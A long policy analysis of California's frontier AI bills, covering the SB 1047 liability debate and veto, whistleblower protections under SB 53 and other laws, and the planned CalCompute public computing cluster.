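A stranger could begin to change a model's behavior with about one 65-millionth of the original amount of training data, and the liability rules would still have required the original developer to take care against the result. This is the most substantial objection to those rules. Supporters could reply that a developer knows about this weakness before publishing the weights, and that reasonable care includes considering it.

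The final text made the rule less clear. It also made the original developer responsible for fine-tuned copies, but if read literally, it included only those whose fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. The cheap modifications that worried the committee might have been excluded. The developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications, so a court would probably not have let it ignore the cheap ones.

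Critics got several other problems fixed. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that the duty to be able to shut down a model applied even to copies the developer no longer controlled, and the final text limited the duty to models the developer controlled. The firm had also objected that the bill covered fine-tuned models however little the fine-tuning cost, and the $10 million condition addressed this. It had warned that competitors could obtain confidential audit material through public records requests, and the final text exempted the audit reports developers gave to the Attorney General from those requests.

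### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, mainly because of which models it covered (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

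In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted mandatory safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He did not mention developers' liability for damages, audits, whistleblowers or CalCompute. He mentioned compute providers only once, in a sentence summarizing the bill.

The message therefore gives no direct evidence that Newsom vetoed the bill over liability. His stated reason may not be the whole explanation either. SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its rules depend no more on where a model is used. SB 53 dropped the Attorney General's power to sue for damages over a catastrophe, so liability may have mattered to him more than he wrote. But it also dropped the audits and customer checks, so comparing the two bills cannot separate the influence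 of those provisions from that of liability.

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that leaders in the field would help the state with AI policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). When Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, it traced the bill's "trust but verify" approach to the working group Newsom had assembled. It also described SB 1047 as plagued by "prescriptive technical mandates", although in August 2024 it had told Newsom that the amended SB 1047 left the details of safety protocols to the companies.

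### Which provisions the letters discussed

Eight letters and the veto message give a rough idea of how much attention each provision received. Besides the authors already mentioned, the letter writers include OpenAI (2024), which opposed the bill, and eight industry and policy groups that signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) assessed the amended bill in a second letter, to the Assembly's speaker. (Anna Eshoo was another California Democrat in the House.) A dash in the table means the author did not discuss the provision.

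| Author and date (2024) | Liability | Customer checks | Audits | Whistleblower protection | CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 23 | Wants it at the center | Wants them deleted | — | Wants it narrowed | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | Opposes | — | Calls them a burden | — | — |
| Lofgren (House Science Committee Democrats), August 7 | Opposes | — | — | Supports | Supports |
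| Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 | — | — | — | Supports | Supports, but funding unclear |
| Anthropic, August 21 | Supports | Lists as unresolved | Worries about ambiguity | Calls it too broad | — |
| OpenAI, August 21 | — | — | — | — | — |
| NetChoice and others, August | Opposes | — | — | — | Regrets its reduction |
| SIIA and CTA, August 30 | Opposes | — | — | — | — |
| Newsom, September 29 | — | One passing mention | — | — | — |

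Six of the nine authors discuss liability in their documents, four discuss whistleblower protection, three discuss CalCompute, two discuss audits and two discuss customer checks. The topics differ even more in how much space they received. Anthropic's seven-page July letter has two sentences on customer checks. Andreessen Horowitz organized 14 pages under seven main objections, none of them about the four measures. It raised audits while arguing that the bill created new civil liability.

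The sample is small and lopsided. Anthropic wrote two of the documents, Lofgren wrote or co-wrote two more, and most of the authors opposed the bill. The table leaves out the academics who argued on both sides, and it doesn't show how newspapers covered the bill. Reporters could easily reduce the bill to liability, though. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* introduced it as a bill to hold makers of large AI programs accountable for major harms.

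Not everyone in the sample focused on liability. OpenAI argued in a letter that national security and competition with China called for federal rules, and Wiener replied that the company had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. OpenAI did not comment on CalCompute, but in the letter it endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill in Congress to widen access to AI research resources.

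The best-known objection from members of Congress came on August 15, when eight California Democrats wrote to Newsom that it was unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users do with their products. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quoted this passage after the veto. The same members had also written in favor of whistleblower protection. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reminded them of this and asked them to pass such protection in Congress.

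### Why liability drew more of the argument

Money is the most obvious reason liability dominated the argument. Fines for compute providers and auditors that broke the rules were capped at $10 million for related violations, but developers had no such cap. Without mass casualties, a cyberattack had to cause at least $500 million in damage to count as a critical harm. If a court held a developer responsible for the full $500 million, the damages alone would be 50 times the cap. Andreessen Horowitz, with more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers, had a reason to oppose this liability and the money to do so.

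But exposure to liability does not predict who opposed the bill. Anthropic would have been liable on the same terms as its competitors, and it asked for more emphasis on liability. It already had a published safety policy, so a test that compared developers' protocols may have worried it less. OpenAI faced the same exposure and did not mention liability in its letter, though a company may prefer not to write down all its reasons for opposing a bill.

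Whistleblower protection and public compute got little attention partly because few people opposed them, and someone asking for a veto has no reason to dwell on the parts they like. Lofgren twice supported both measures while urging legislators to reject the bill, and the NetChoice coalition counted the cuts to CalCompute among its reasons for a veto. Only Anthropic objected to the whistleblower clause, and it accepted the principle. This explanation fits the letters well, but it does not cover audits and customer checks, which had critics and no defenders among the letter writers.

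CalCompute was also at a disadvantage because it had no cost yet to fight about and no benefit that a university could count on. The August version could take effect only if a later budget paid for it, and even then it would produce only a plan for the cluster. Lofgren and Eshoo noted that the source of the money was unclear, and the NetChoice coalition warned that the cluster might never exist.

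Some people thought the customer checks duplicated federal rules. Anthropic gave this as a reason to delete them, writing that they repeated "existing federal requirements". This was mistaken, because the Commerce Department's rule was still only a proposal and would not have covered American customers. The belief could still have discouraged people from arguing about the customer checks, but not about the other three measures.

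The letters suggest that the provisions were not too technical to argue about. Andreessen Horowitz discussed the growth rate of training compute and the number of models above 3 × 10^25 operations. The NetChoice coalition explained why discounts and custom contracts make it hard to calculate an average market price for cloud computing. Both groups were willing to go into technical detail when it determined who would be covered. Technicality may have mattered more to newspapers and the public, but letters to politicians are poor evidence of that.

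Anthropic's explanation of the opposition conflicts with the idea that liability caused most of it. In July, Anthropic attributed much of the opposition to provisions outside the bill's "safety core", including state enforcement before any harm, new agencies, uniform pricing and customer checks. The other letters only partly support this explanation. Andreessen Horowitz attacked the powers of the new state office and the penalties that did not depend on harm, and OpenAI thought states should leave such work to federal agencies. But among the letter writers, only Anthropic objected to the customer checks, so they can hardly account for much of the opposition.

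The letters best support two explanations: liability threatened the largest costs, and two of the other measures had almost no opponents. Neither explains why people wrote so little about audits, which could have been expensive for developers and might have exposed their internal practices. Perhaps audits seemed like part of the liability rules. Auditors would have assessed whether developers met all their duties, including the duty of reasonable care, and Anthropic's main worry was that this would bring back enforcement before harm in another form.

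### The case for concentrating on liability

Some would reply that liability deserved the attention because it gave the bill most of its force. Anthropic made the best version of this argument in August, when it wrote that if a law requires companies only to publish their safety practices, they can declare very weak ones and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. Liability gives a company a reason to write a protocol that works, since a court may later examine it.

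The bill's penalties support this view. If a developer refused to hire an auditor, the Attorney General could only have asked a court to order the audit, unless the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, in which case the developer could have been fined. Audits and whistleblower reports would have mattered partly as evidence, because a report that a company had ignored its own protocol would have been very useful to the state in a later lawsuit.

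The argument holds only if the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do. A catastrophe could cost more than a company is worth, which is the most it could pay, so its managers may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Some may also doubt that a catastrophe will happen. Anthropic thought its approach should appeal to honest skeptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in and accept the consequences if they were wrong. But the people killed in a catastrophe would also bear those consequences, without having made that choice.

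Liability also could not have replaced two of the four measures. Without customer checks, the state might not have known whom to sue, and suing developers would not have given researchers the computing power CalCompute was meant to provide.

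## Whistleblower protection, from the 2024 disputes to the laws of 2025 and 2026

Before 2025, California's general whistleblower law did not protect employees who reported dangers that broke no law. The law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers every industry and forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who tells a government agency or a superior about something she has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. An engineer who thought in 2024 that a new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon would have struggled to rely on this law, because releasing such a model broke no obvious law.

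The section also leaves out contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that frontier AI companies often hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

At OpenAI, a contract could also discourage employees from speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, had to choose between signing a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused to sign. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and the law offered him little help.

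William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, described the terms at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that September. According to San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, he testified that employees who did not sign would lose all their equity and that those who did could not tell anyone about it.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June 18 analysis of SB 1047 with a quotation from the letter.

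### SB 1047's clause and SB 53's

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) both let workers report certain dangers that break no law. SB 1047 did this for almost everyone who worked for a developer, while SB 53 does it for a much smaller group. The table compares the whistleblower sections of the two final texts.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
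|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Which dangers | An unreasonable risk that an AI model will cause or materially enable critical harm | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
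| To whom | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Anonymous internal channel | At every developer of a covered model, open to contractors' staff | At large frontier developers, for covered employees |
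| Burden of proof | No rule | Moves to the developer once the employee shows a link |
| Remedies | Court orders | Court orders and attorney's fees |

SB 53 calls the people in its smaller group "covered employees", and nobody yet knows how many there are. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the term to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. It considers the broad reading more likely, which would cover most employees whose work relates to safety.

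The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what covered employees can report. An engineer who expects a model to cause 49 deaths has not identified a catastrophic risk unless she also expects enough serious injuries or property damage to cross the thresholds. The harm must come from a single incident, so hundreds of deaths in separate accidents may not count. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that people direct, so it would not cover the danger in the earlier power grid example. The engineer in that example could still report the skipped test, because the company had broken a public promise. SB 1047 would have let her report the danger too, because its definition of critical harm included such attacks.

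SB 53 protects a covered employee who raises a problem with her manager first, which SB 1047 would not clearly have done. The vetoed bill prohibited retaliation only for reports to two state officials. An employee who told her manager about a legal but dangerous practice would have had no clear protection under that clause, and the general law would not have helped her either.

A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously within the company. It must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. SB 1047 had similar rules and would also have required developers to keep these records for seven years.

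An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. An employee who honestly misreads a test result and reports a danger that a careful colleague would have ruled out has used the channel properly, but she may have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who she is and fires her. The Institute for Law & AI adds that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying.

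The number of companies that must run such a channel depends on training figures that are only partly public. On January 26, 2026, the institute counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large.

An employee who sues must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

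This helps with a problem that Sayidali and colleagues illustrate with a case from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A rule that makes the employer prove its reasons would make such a case easier to bring, but only if the concerns qualify for protection. Harm to children from a consumer product would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee with that concern would usually need to show that she suspected a violation of law.

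A court can issue a temporary order against the employer if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the rules. When deciding, the court must consider whether the employer's conduct would frighten other employees out of reporting. The order stays in force while the employer appeals.

Lawyers and critics disagree about whether an employee can also win damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, states that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffered. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and a proper time limit for suing. SB 53's whistleblower section mentions court orders and attorney's fees but not damages. It also preserves every remedy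 available under other state laws, so an employee who reported lawbreaking can still use the general whistleblower law. The uncertainty is greatest for an employee who reported only a danger that broke no law, the kind of report that SB 53 newly protects. She cannot use the general law and may have to persuade a court that the new section implies a right to damages.

Public penalties are small. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes:

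$500,000,000 ÷ 365 ÷ 24 = about $57,000 an hour

$10,000 ÷ $57,000 = about 0.175 hours

The fine is one hundredth of SB 53's maximum for other violations. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, so the question of damages matters more.

**Exit agreements.** SB 53 also forbids a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. OpenAI could no longer use a non-disparagement agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. It is less clear whether a contract "prevents" a report if it only takes away the equity of someone who makes one, or whether a person who has already left still counts as an employee. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, but the law does not expressly protect anyone who speaks to the public, even in an emergency.

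### Two engineers who see the same danger

Suppose a large frontier developer in California has an unreleased model that can give expert help with biological weapons. The developer keeps the model's weights on a server that hundreds of employees can access with a shared password. A security engineer and a product engineer both notice this. Each reasonably believes that a criminal group could steal the weights and use the model to kill more than 50 people.

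In the first case, the company's safety framework has no rule about this server and the company has broken no law. The security engineer's job is to protect the weights. SB 53's whistleblower section counts unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death, injury or loss of property, so she is probably responsible for addressing that risk. That would make her a covered employee, protected from retaliation if she reported the danger to the Attorney General or her manager. The product engineer designs the chatbot's menus and has no responsibility for such incidents, so SB 53 would not stop the company from firing him for making the same report.

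If the company had promised in its published framework that only ten named people could reach the weights, the shared password would break the law, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The product engineer could report that violation under the general whistleblower law, a right that SB 53 expressly preserves.

| What the engineer reports | Security engineer | Product engineer |
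|---|---|---|
| The danger alone, to the Attorney General or a manager | Probably protected | Not protected |
| The broken promise, to the Attorney General or a manager | Protected | Protected by the general law |
| Either one, to a newspaper | No express protection | No express protection |

The server is equally dangerous in both cases, but the product engineer's protection depends on what his employer chose to promise, so a company that writes a vague framework leaves most of its staff with less they can safely report. An outside contractor who noticed the shared password would have no protection for either report under these two laws, unless a court ruled that she was an employee.

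### The amendments of September 2025

An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected both engineers. The first version protected employees generally when they reported what it called a "critical risk". The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought that experts who warned of such risks clearly needed stronger protection because the models were complex, opaque and subject to little regulatory oversight. By July the bill also covered outside firms that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, and those firms' employees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

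Legislators then rewrote the clause in early September, days before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated September 11, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The list omits that most employees also lost the right to report a danger that breaks no law. The rewrite also changed which harms people could report. The July version set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, and the final text lowered that number to 50. But the final text dropped cyberattacks in which a model merely assists, and harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" rather than a single incident.

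The narrowing went against the advice of Newsom's own working group, which recommended in June 2025 that the state protect all employees, contractors and third parties. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy had supported early drafts, but both told San Francisco Public Press that the final version disappointed them. The newspaper also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads. Those laws protect contractors as well as employees and cover safety hazards in general, with no minimum number of deaths.

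Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. He said the sponsors took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and to avoid whistleblowers dragging them through disputes "in public or in private".

SB 53 protects reports to government authorities and within the company, but not to the press, which weakens the trade secrets argument. It also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The Attorney General can share them with the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. Extending the same rules to product engineers or contractors would therefore have exposed few secrets to competitors. Gandhi's worry about disputes in private is more persuasive,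 since each additional protected person could bring a weak claim that the company would have to answer.

Some of the criticism also goes too far. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a violation of the law or a danger from a catastrophic risk, which by its nature has not happened yet. San Francisco Public Press reported that employees mostly have protection only after somebody has been hurt, because three of the law's critical safety incidents require actual harm. But SB 53 uses the definition of those incidents to decide which employees are covered, not what they may report. Employees also need only reasonable cause, not proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated the difficulty when she said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. An employee may still find it hard to judge whether a new kind of accident would injure 30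 people or 60, and the Institute for Law & AI expects this uncertainty to discourage some people from reporting.

Wiener, who wrote both bills, told the newspaper he thought SB 53 protected reports made before harm as well as after, which matches the text. He also described protecting reports of lawful practices as a bold new step. This protection was new for California's AI companies, but the federal laws for other industries and the state's law for health care workers already provided it.

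It is unclear who asked for the September changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organizations involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Part of the September changes resembles Anthropic's 2024 request for a narrower clause in SB 1047, but that isn't evidence that the company repeated the request.

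### After a report

A protected report may reach someone with no power to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If the security engineer reports the shared password and the framework doesn't cover it, the state can protect her job but can't make the company change the password.

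The institute also criticizes the lack of guaranteed confidentiality for people who report to the state, but this is only partly right. SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and according to the Assembly committee's September analysis, officials must keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review. The analysis describes no such duty after that review.

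Official figures on the use of these rules will start to appear in 2027, when the Attorney General must begin publishing a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. The summary will leave out complaints that stay inside a company, and it need not include reports that other employees make under the general law, so it could show little activity even if people raise many concerns.

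For now, the evidence about AI whistleblowers consists of individual cases. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, told the 2024 Senate hearing that a whistleblower stands alone against a rich company whose lawyers will exploit the smallest mistake. San Francisco Public Press found that the people who testified at the hearing or signed the "right to warn" letter had continued their careers. It also cited a Washington Post report on whistleblowers at Meta who faced years of unemployment. These cases show that whistleblowing can damage a career, but not how often it does. They also leave out the people whistleblower laws most need to reach, those who saw a danger and kept quiet.

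### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but employees there may still have better protection than in California. New York's general labor law already covers people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the law also protects contractors and applies even if the danger threatens only one person. Both the product engineer with the shared password and the contractor could report the danger itself under this law.

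Illinois followed California in putting whistleblower protection into its frontier AI law. The European Union's general whistleblower directive also protects members of a whistleblower's family. California has no equivalent. This could matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI and an employer could put pressure on one by punishing the other.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

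Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with support from both parties. As Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. They could report two kinds of problem:

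- a security vulnerability, meaning a lapse that could let outsiders such as foreign entities steal or acquire AI technology
- an AI violation, meaning a breach of federal law on AI or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill would settle several questions that California left open. Both engineers could report the shared password as a security vulnerability, whatever their jobs and whatever the company had promised. The bill would also protect former employees, which could help people in Kokotajlo's position. They would have six years to bring a claim.

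Grassley's bill would let employees sue over retaliation but offers no reward for reporting, even to an employee with $2 million in equity at stake. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, can pay people who report securities fraud. The False Claims Act, a separate federal law, lets a person sue a company on the government's behalf and share in the money recovered, but it applies to fraud against the government and would not cover most safety concerns.

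In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had blocked another AI bill that way on September 16. That bill, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would have required an emergency shutdown switch in advanced models. Paul objected because he thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Grassley's bill would require less of companies, since it does not regulate how they build their models. But it was still pending on November 5, so AI workers depended on state laws and whatever protection existing federal law gave them.

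## Public compute and CalCompute, 2024 to 2026

California's legislature included a plan for a public computing cluster in both of its frontier AI safety bills. This is the only one of the four measures that depends on public money, and the state had apparently provided none by December 2026. An independent group was writing the report that SB 53 had assigned to a state consortium.

### Why a safety bill would include computing power

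Research on large models requires hardware that few universities own. A model with 400 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 800 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher needs at least ten of them to load the model, and more to fine-tune it or record what happens inside it. Researchers who can't get the chips have to study smaller models or rely on what the companies publish about the large ones.

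Supporters also had a political reason to include a public computing cluster in the bill. Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it favors the biggest companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't. Supporters could reply that the cluster would help smaller companies get computing power. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) included a finding that the state has an essential role in making compute accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. SB 53's findings do not mention access to compute, but the Economic Security Project, whose California arm co-sponsored that bill, promoted CalCompute as infrastructure for startups, researchers and entrepreneurs.

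### What the two bills provide

Both bills called for a 14-member consortium to plan the CalCompute cluster. The cluster had to include a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform and staff to run it and train its users. If the consortium placed CalCompute within the University of California, the preferred location in both bills, the university could accept private donations for it, and neither bill barred AI companies from donating.

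SB 1047 let the Secretary of Government Operations choose eight members and legislative leaders choose six, from a list of eligible groups with no guaranteed seats. The California Legislature fixed the seats in SB 53:

| Seats | Who fills them | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Universities, other academic research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
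| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labor organizations of affected workers | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Stakeholder groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates | Senate Rules Committee |

Members receive expenses but no pay. The consortium must produce a report covering existing computing infrastructure in the state, the cost of CalCompute and possible funding, its governance, a process for choosing users and projects, the technology workforce, partnerships with private organizations, and the use of current public employees. None of these topics concerns safety research. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) must send the report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, a year later than under SB 1047. The consortium then dissolves, and SB 53 does not assign anyone to build the cluster.

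The whole section, including the consortium and the deadline, depends on an appropriation in a budget or another measure. The Economic Security Project's statement that SB 53 "creates CalCompute" was therefore premature, because the law provides only for a plan, and only once money is appropriated.

### What had happened by December 2026

In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, reported on its website that nobody had been appointed to the consortium because the legislature had not funded it. The coalition was looking for candidates to nominate. That month the state budget left out CalCompute, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). Daniel Romo, director of what is now called the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, said his independent group then formed the consortium itself, with GovOps' approval.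 The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and representatives of other organizations, such as New York's Empire AI.

Romo's consortium is not the one described in SB 53, which requires state officials to appoint the members. GovOps could still send the group's report to the legislature, but without an appropriation, the agency has no clear legal duty to submit anything.

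The group had very little money. In a crowdfunding appeal in mid-2026, CalCompute, a nonprofit that had taken the planned cluster's name, asked for $13,700 to help it write the report, with $3,700 for AI language models to assist with research and writing and $10,000 to rent computing power. It planned to finish its cost analysis in September, its work on governance in October and the rest in December. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, showed no filing. In early December, the group still expected to meet the January deadline.

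GovOps published its own recommendations on AI safety on November 16. It proposed a publicly owned and operated CalCompute that independent researchers could use to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organizations would fund CalCompute. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

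The surcharge would take time to raise much money, because California does not yet license these organizations or require frontier developers to hire them. For a 10 percent surcharge to raise $25 million a year, developers would have to spend $250 million a year on verification.

Some California colleges are building their own data centers and designing alternatives to ChatGPT rather than waiting for the state, and the University of California and the community colleges are discussing an expansion, according to Echelman (2026) in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*. Researchers can also share chips through the National Research Platform, a network of institutions led by the director of the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses* lists 82 member institutions and 1,465 graphics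 processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most used for AI. The GPUs are spread over 126 data centers, an average of fewer than 12 in each. This arrangement suits many small projects, but training one large model takes thousands of closely connected chips.

### New York's cluster and the federal program

New York secured money for its public computing center at the start. In January 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI, a center at the University at Buffalo that universities in the state would share. The plan called for more than $400 million, with up to $275 million from the state and the rest from universities and private donors. Empire AI was meant for researchers at its member institutions, whereas SB 53 has the consortium recommend who should be able to use CalCompute.

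The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal program to give U.S. researchers and educators access to computing power, data and software. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later, using resources from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The CREATE AI Act, which OpenAI endorsed in its letter against SB 1047, would establish the full program in law.

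Both amounts come from the original plans, so they give a sense of the ambition rather than the number of working chips. New York's plan was worth roughly 29,000 times what the California group asked donors for, but the California group wanted money only to write a report.

### What 100 million dollars would buy

Assume California has $100 million to spend on compute and can rent an H100 for $2 an hour. Prices vary with the market and contract length.

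$100,000,000 ÷ $2 = 50 million chip-hours

At the chip speed assumed earlier for SB 1047's thresholds, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69.4 million chip-hours:

69.4 million × $2 = about $139 million

The whole budget would cover 72 percent of the cost of one such run. Safety experiments cost far less. The three in the table are examples, since these experiments vary enormously in size.

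| Project | Chip-hours | Cost | Number that $100 million would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model at the 10^26 threshold | 69 million | $139 million | 0.72 |
| Train a small model from scratch to study how a fault develops (512 chips for two weeks) | 172,032 | $344,064 | About 290 |
| Study the inner workings of a large published model (64 chips for a week) | 10,752 | $21,504 | About 4,650 |
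| Fine-tune a smaller published model and test whether its safeguards survive (8 chips for a day) | 192 | $384 | About 260,000 |

If the middle-sized study of a published model is typical, one training run at the threshold uses as much compute as about 6,500 safety experiments.

SB 53 requires a fully owned platform, so renting would not be enough. Suppose owning a chip costs $50,000 over four years, including its share of the servers, building, electricity and staff. The budget then pays for 2,000 chips, which could supply 70 million chip-hours if they never stood idle. To match the rental price, each chip would have to run for 25,000 of the 35,040 hours in four years, or 71 percent of the time. Training a model at the 10^26 threshold would occupy all 2,000 chips for nearly all four years. The group writing the report plans to examine the choice between renting and owning.

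At the same cost of $50,000 per chip, New York's $400 million would pay for 8,000 chips and the $2.6 billion recommended for NAIRR would pay for 52,000. Those are upper limits because both plans included other expenses.

### Objections to a public cluster

CalCompute would be too small to matter for training frontier models, but the table shows how much other research it could support. A stronger objection is that small experiments don't need a state cluster, because a university can cover a $384 experiment from an ordinary grant and the state could give researchers vouchers to rent chips. Public ownership makes more sense for projects that need hundreds of chips for weeks. It also makes more sense for work with medical or student records, which the CalCompute group thinks small institutions could handle more easily on a public system than under costly vendor contracts.

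The chips would also become outdated quickly. If the performance available per dollar doubles every two years, a new cluster costing about $25 million will match a $100 million cluster bought four years earlier. Every owner of AI chips has this problem, and old chips can still run small experiments. But a company can replace its chips out of revenue, while the University of California, after a one-time appropriation, would have to ask for more public money or find donors. The proposed surcharge would help because it would bring in money every year.

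The criticism that CalCompute is a subsidy with little connection to safety is harder to answer from the text of SB 53. The law requires the consortium to promote AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but it sets aside no computing time for safety research. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the cluster's purpose was to support "AI research and safety testing", and GovOps took a similar view in November 2026. Romo welcomed the agency's proposal but told StateScoop that safety oversight was "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". He wants communities to have more control over the technology.

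The legislature could settle this by reserving part of the cluster for safety work. A fifth of the 50 million chip-hours would be enough for about 930 of the middle-sized experiments.

A public cluster could also create risks. For example, someone could use it to remove the safeguards from a published model and then plan a cyberattack with that model. The CalCompute group intends to study whether people could abuse the system and what safeguards should apply to their work.

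SB 1047's customer checks applied to any "person" operating a large cluster, and the bill defined a person as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization, so a state university running CalCompute would probably have been exempt. With 2,000 H100s, the cluster would also have been too slow to trigger the checks, reaching only about 2 percent of the required computing speed if one counts 16-bit operations. SB 53 contains no customer checks.

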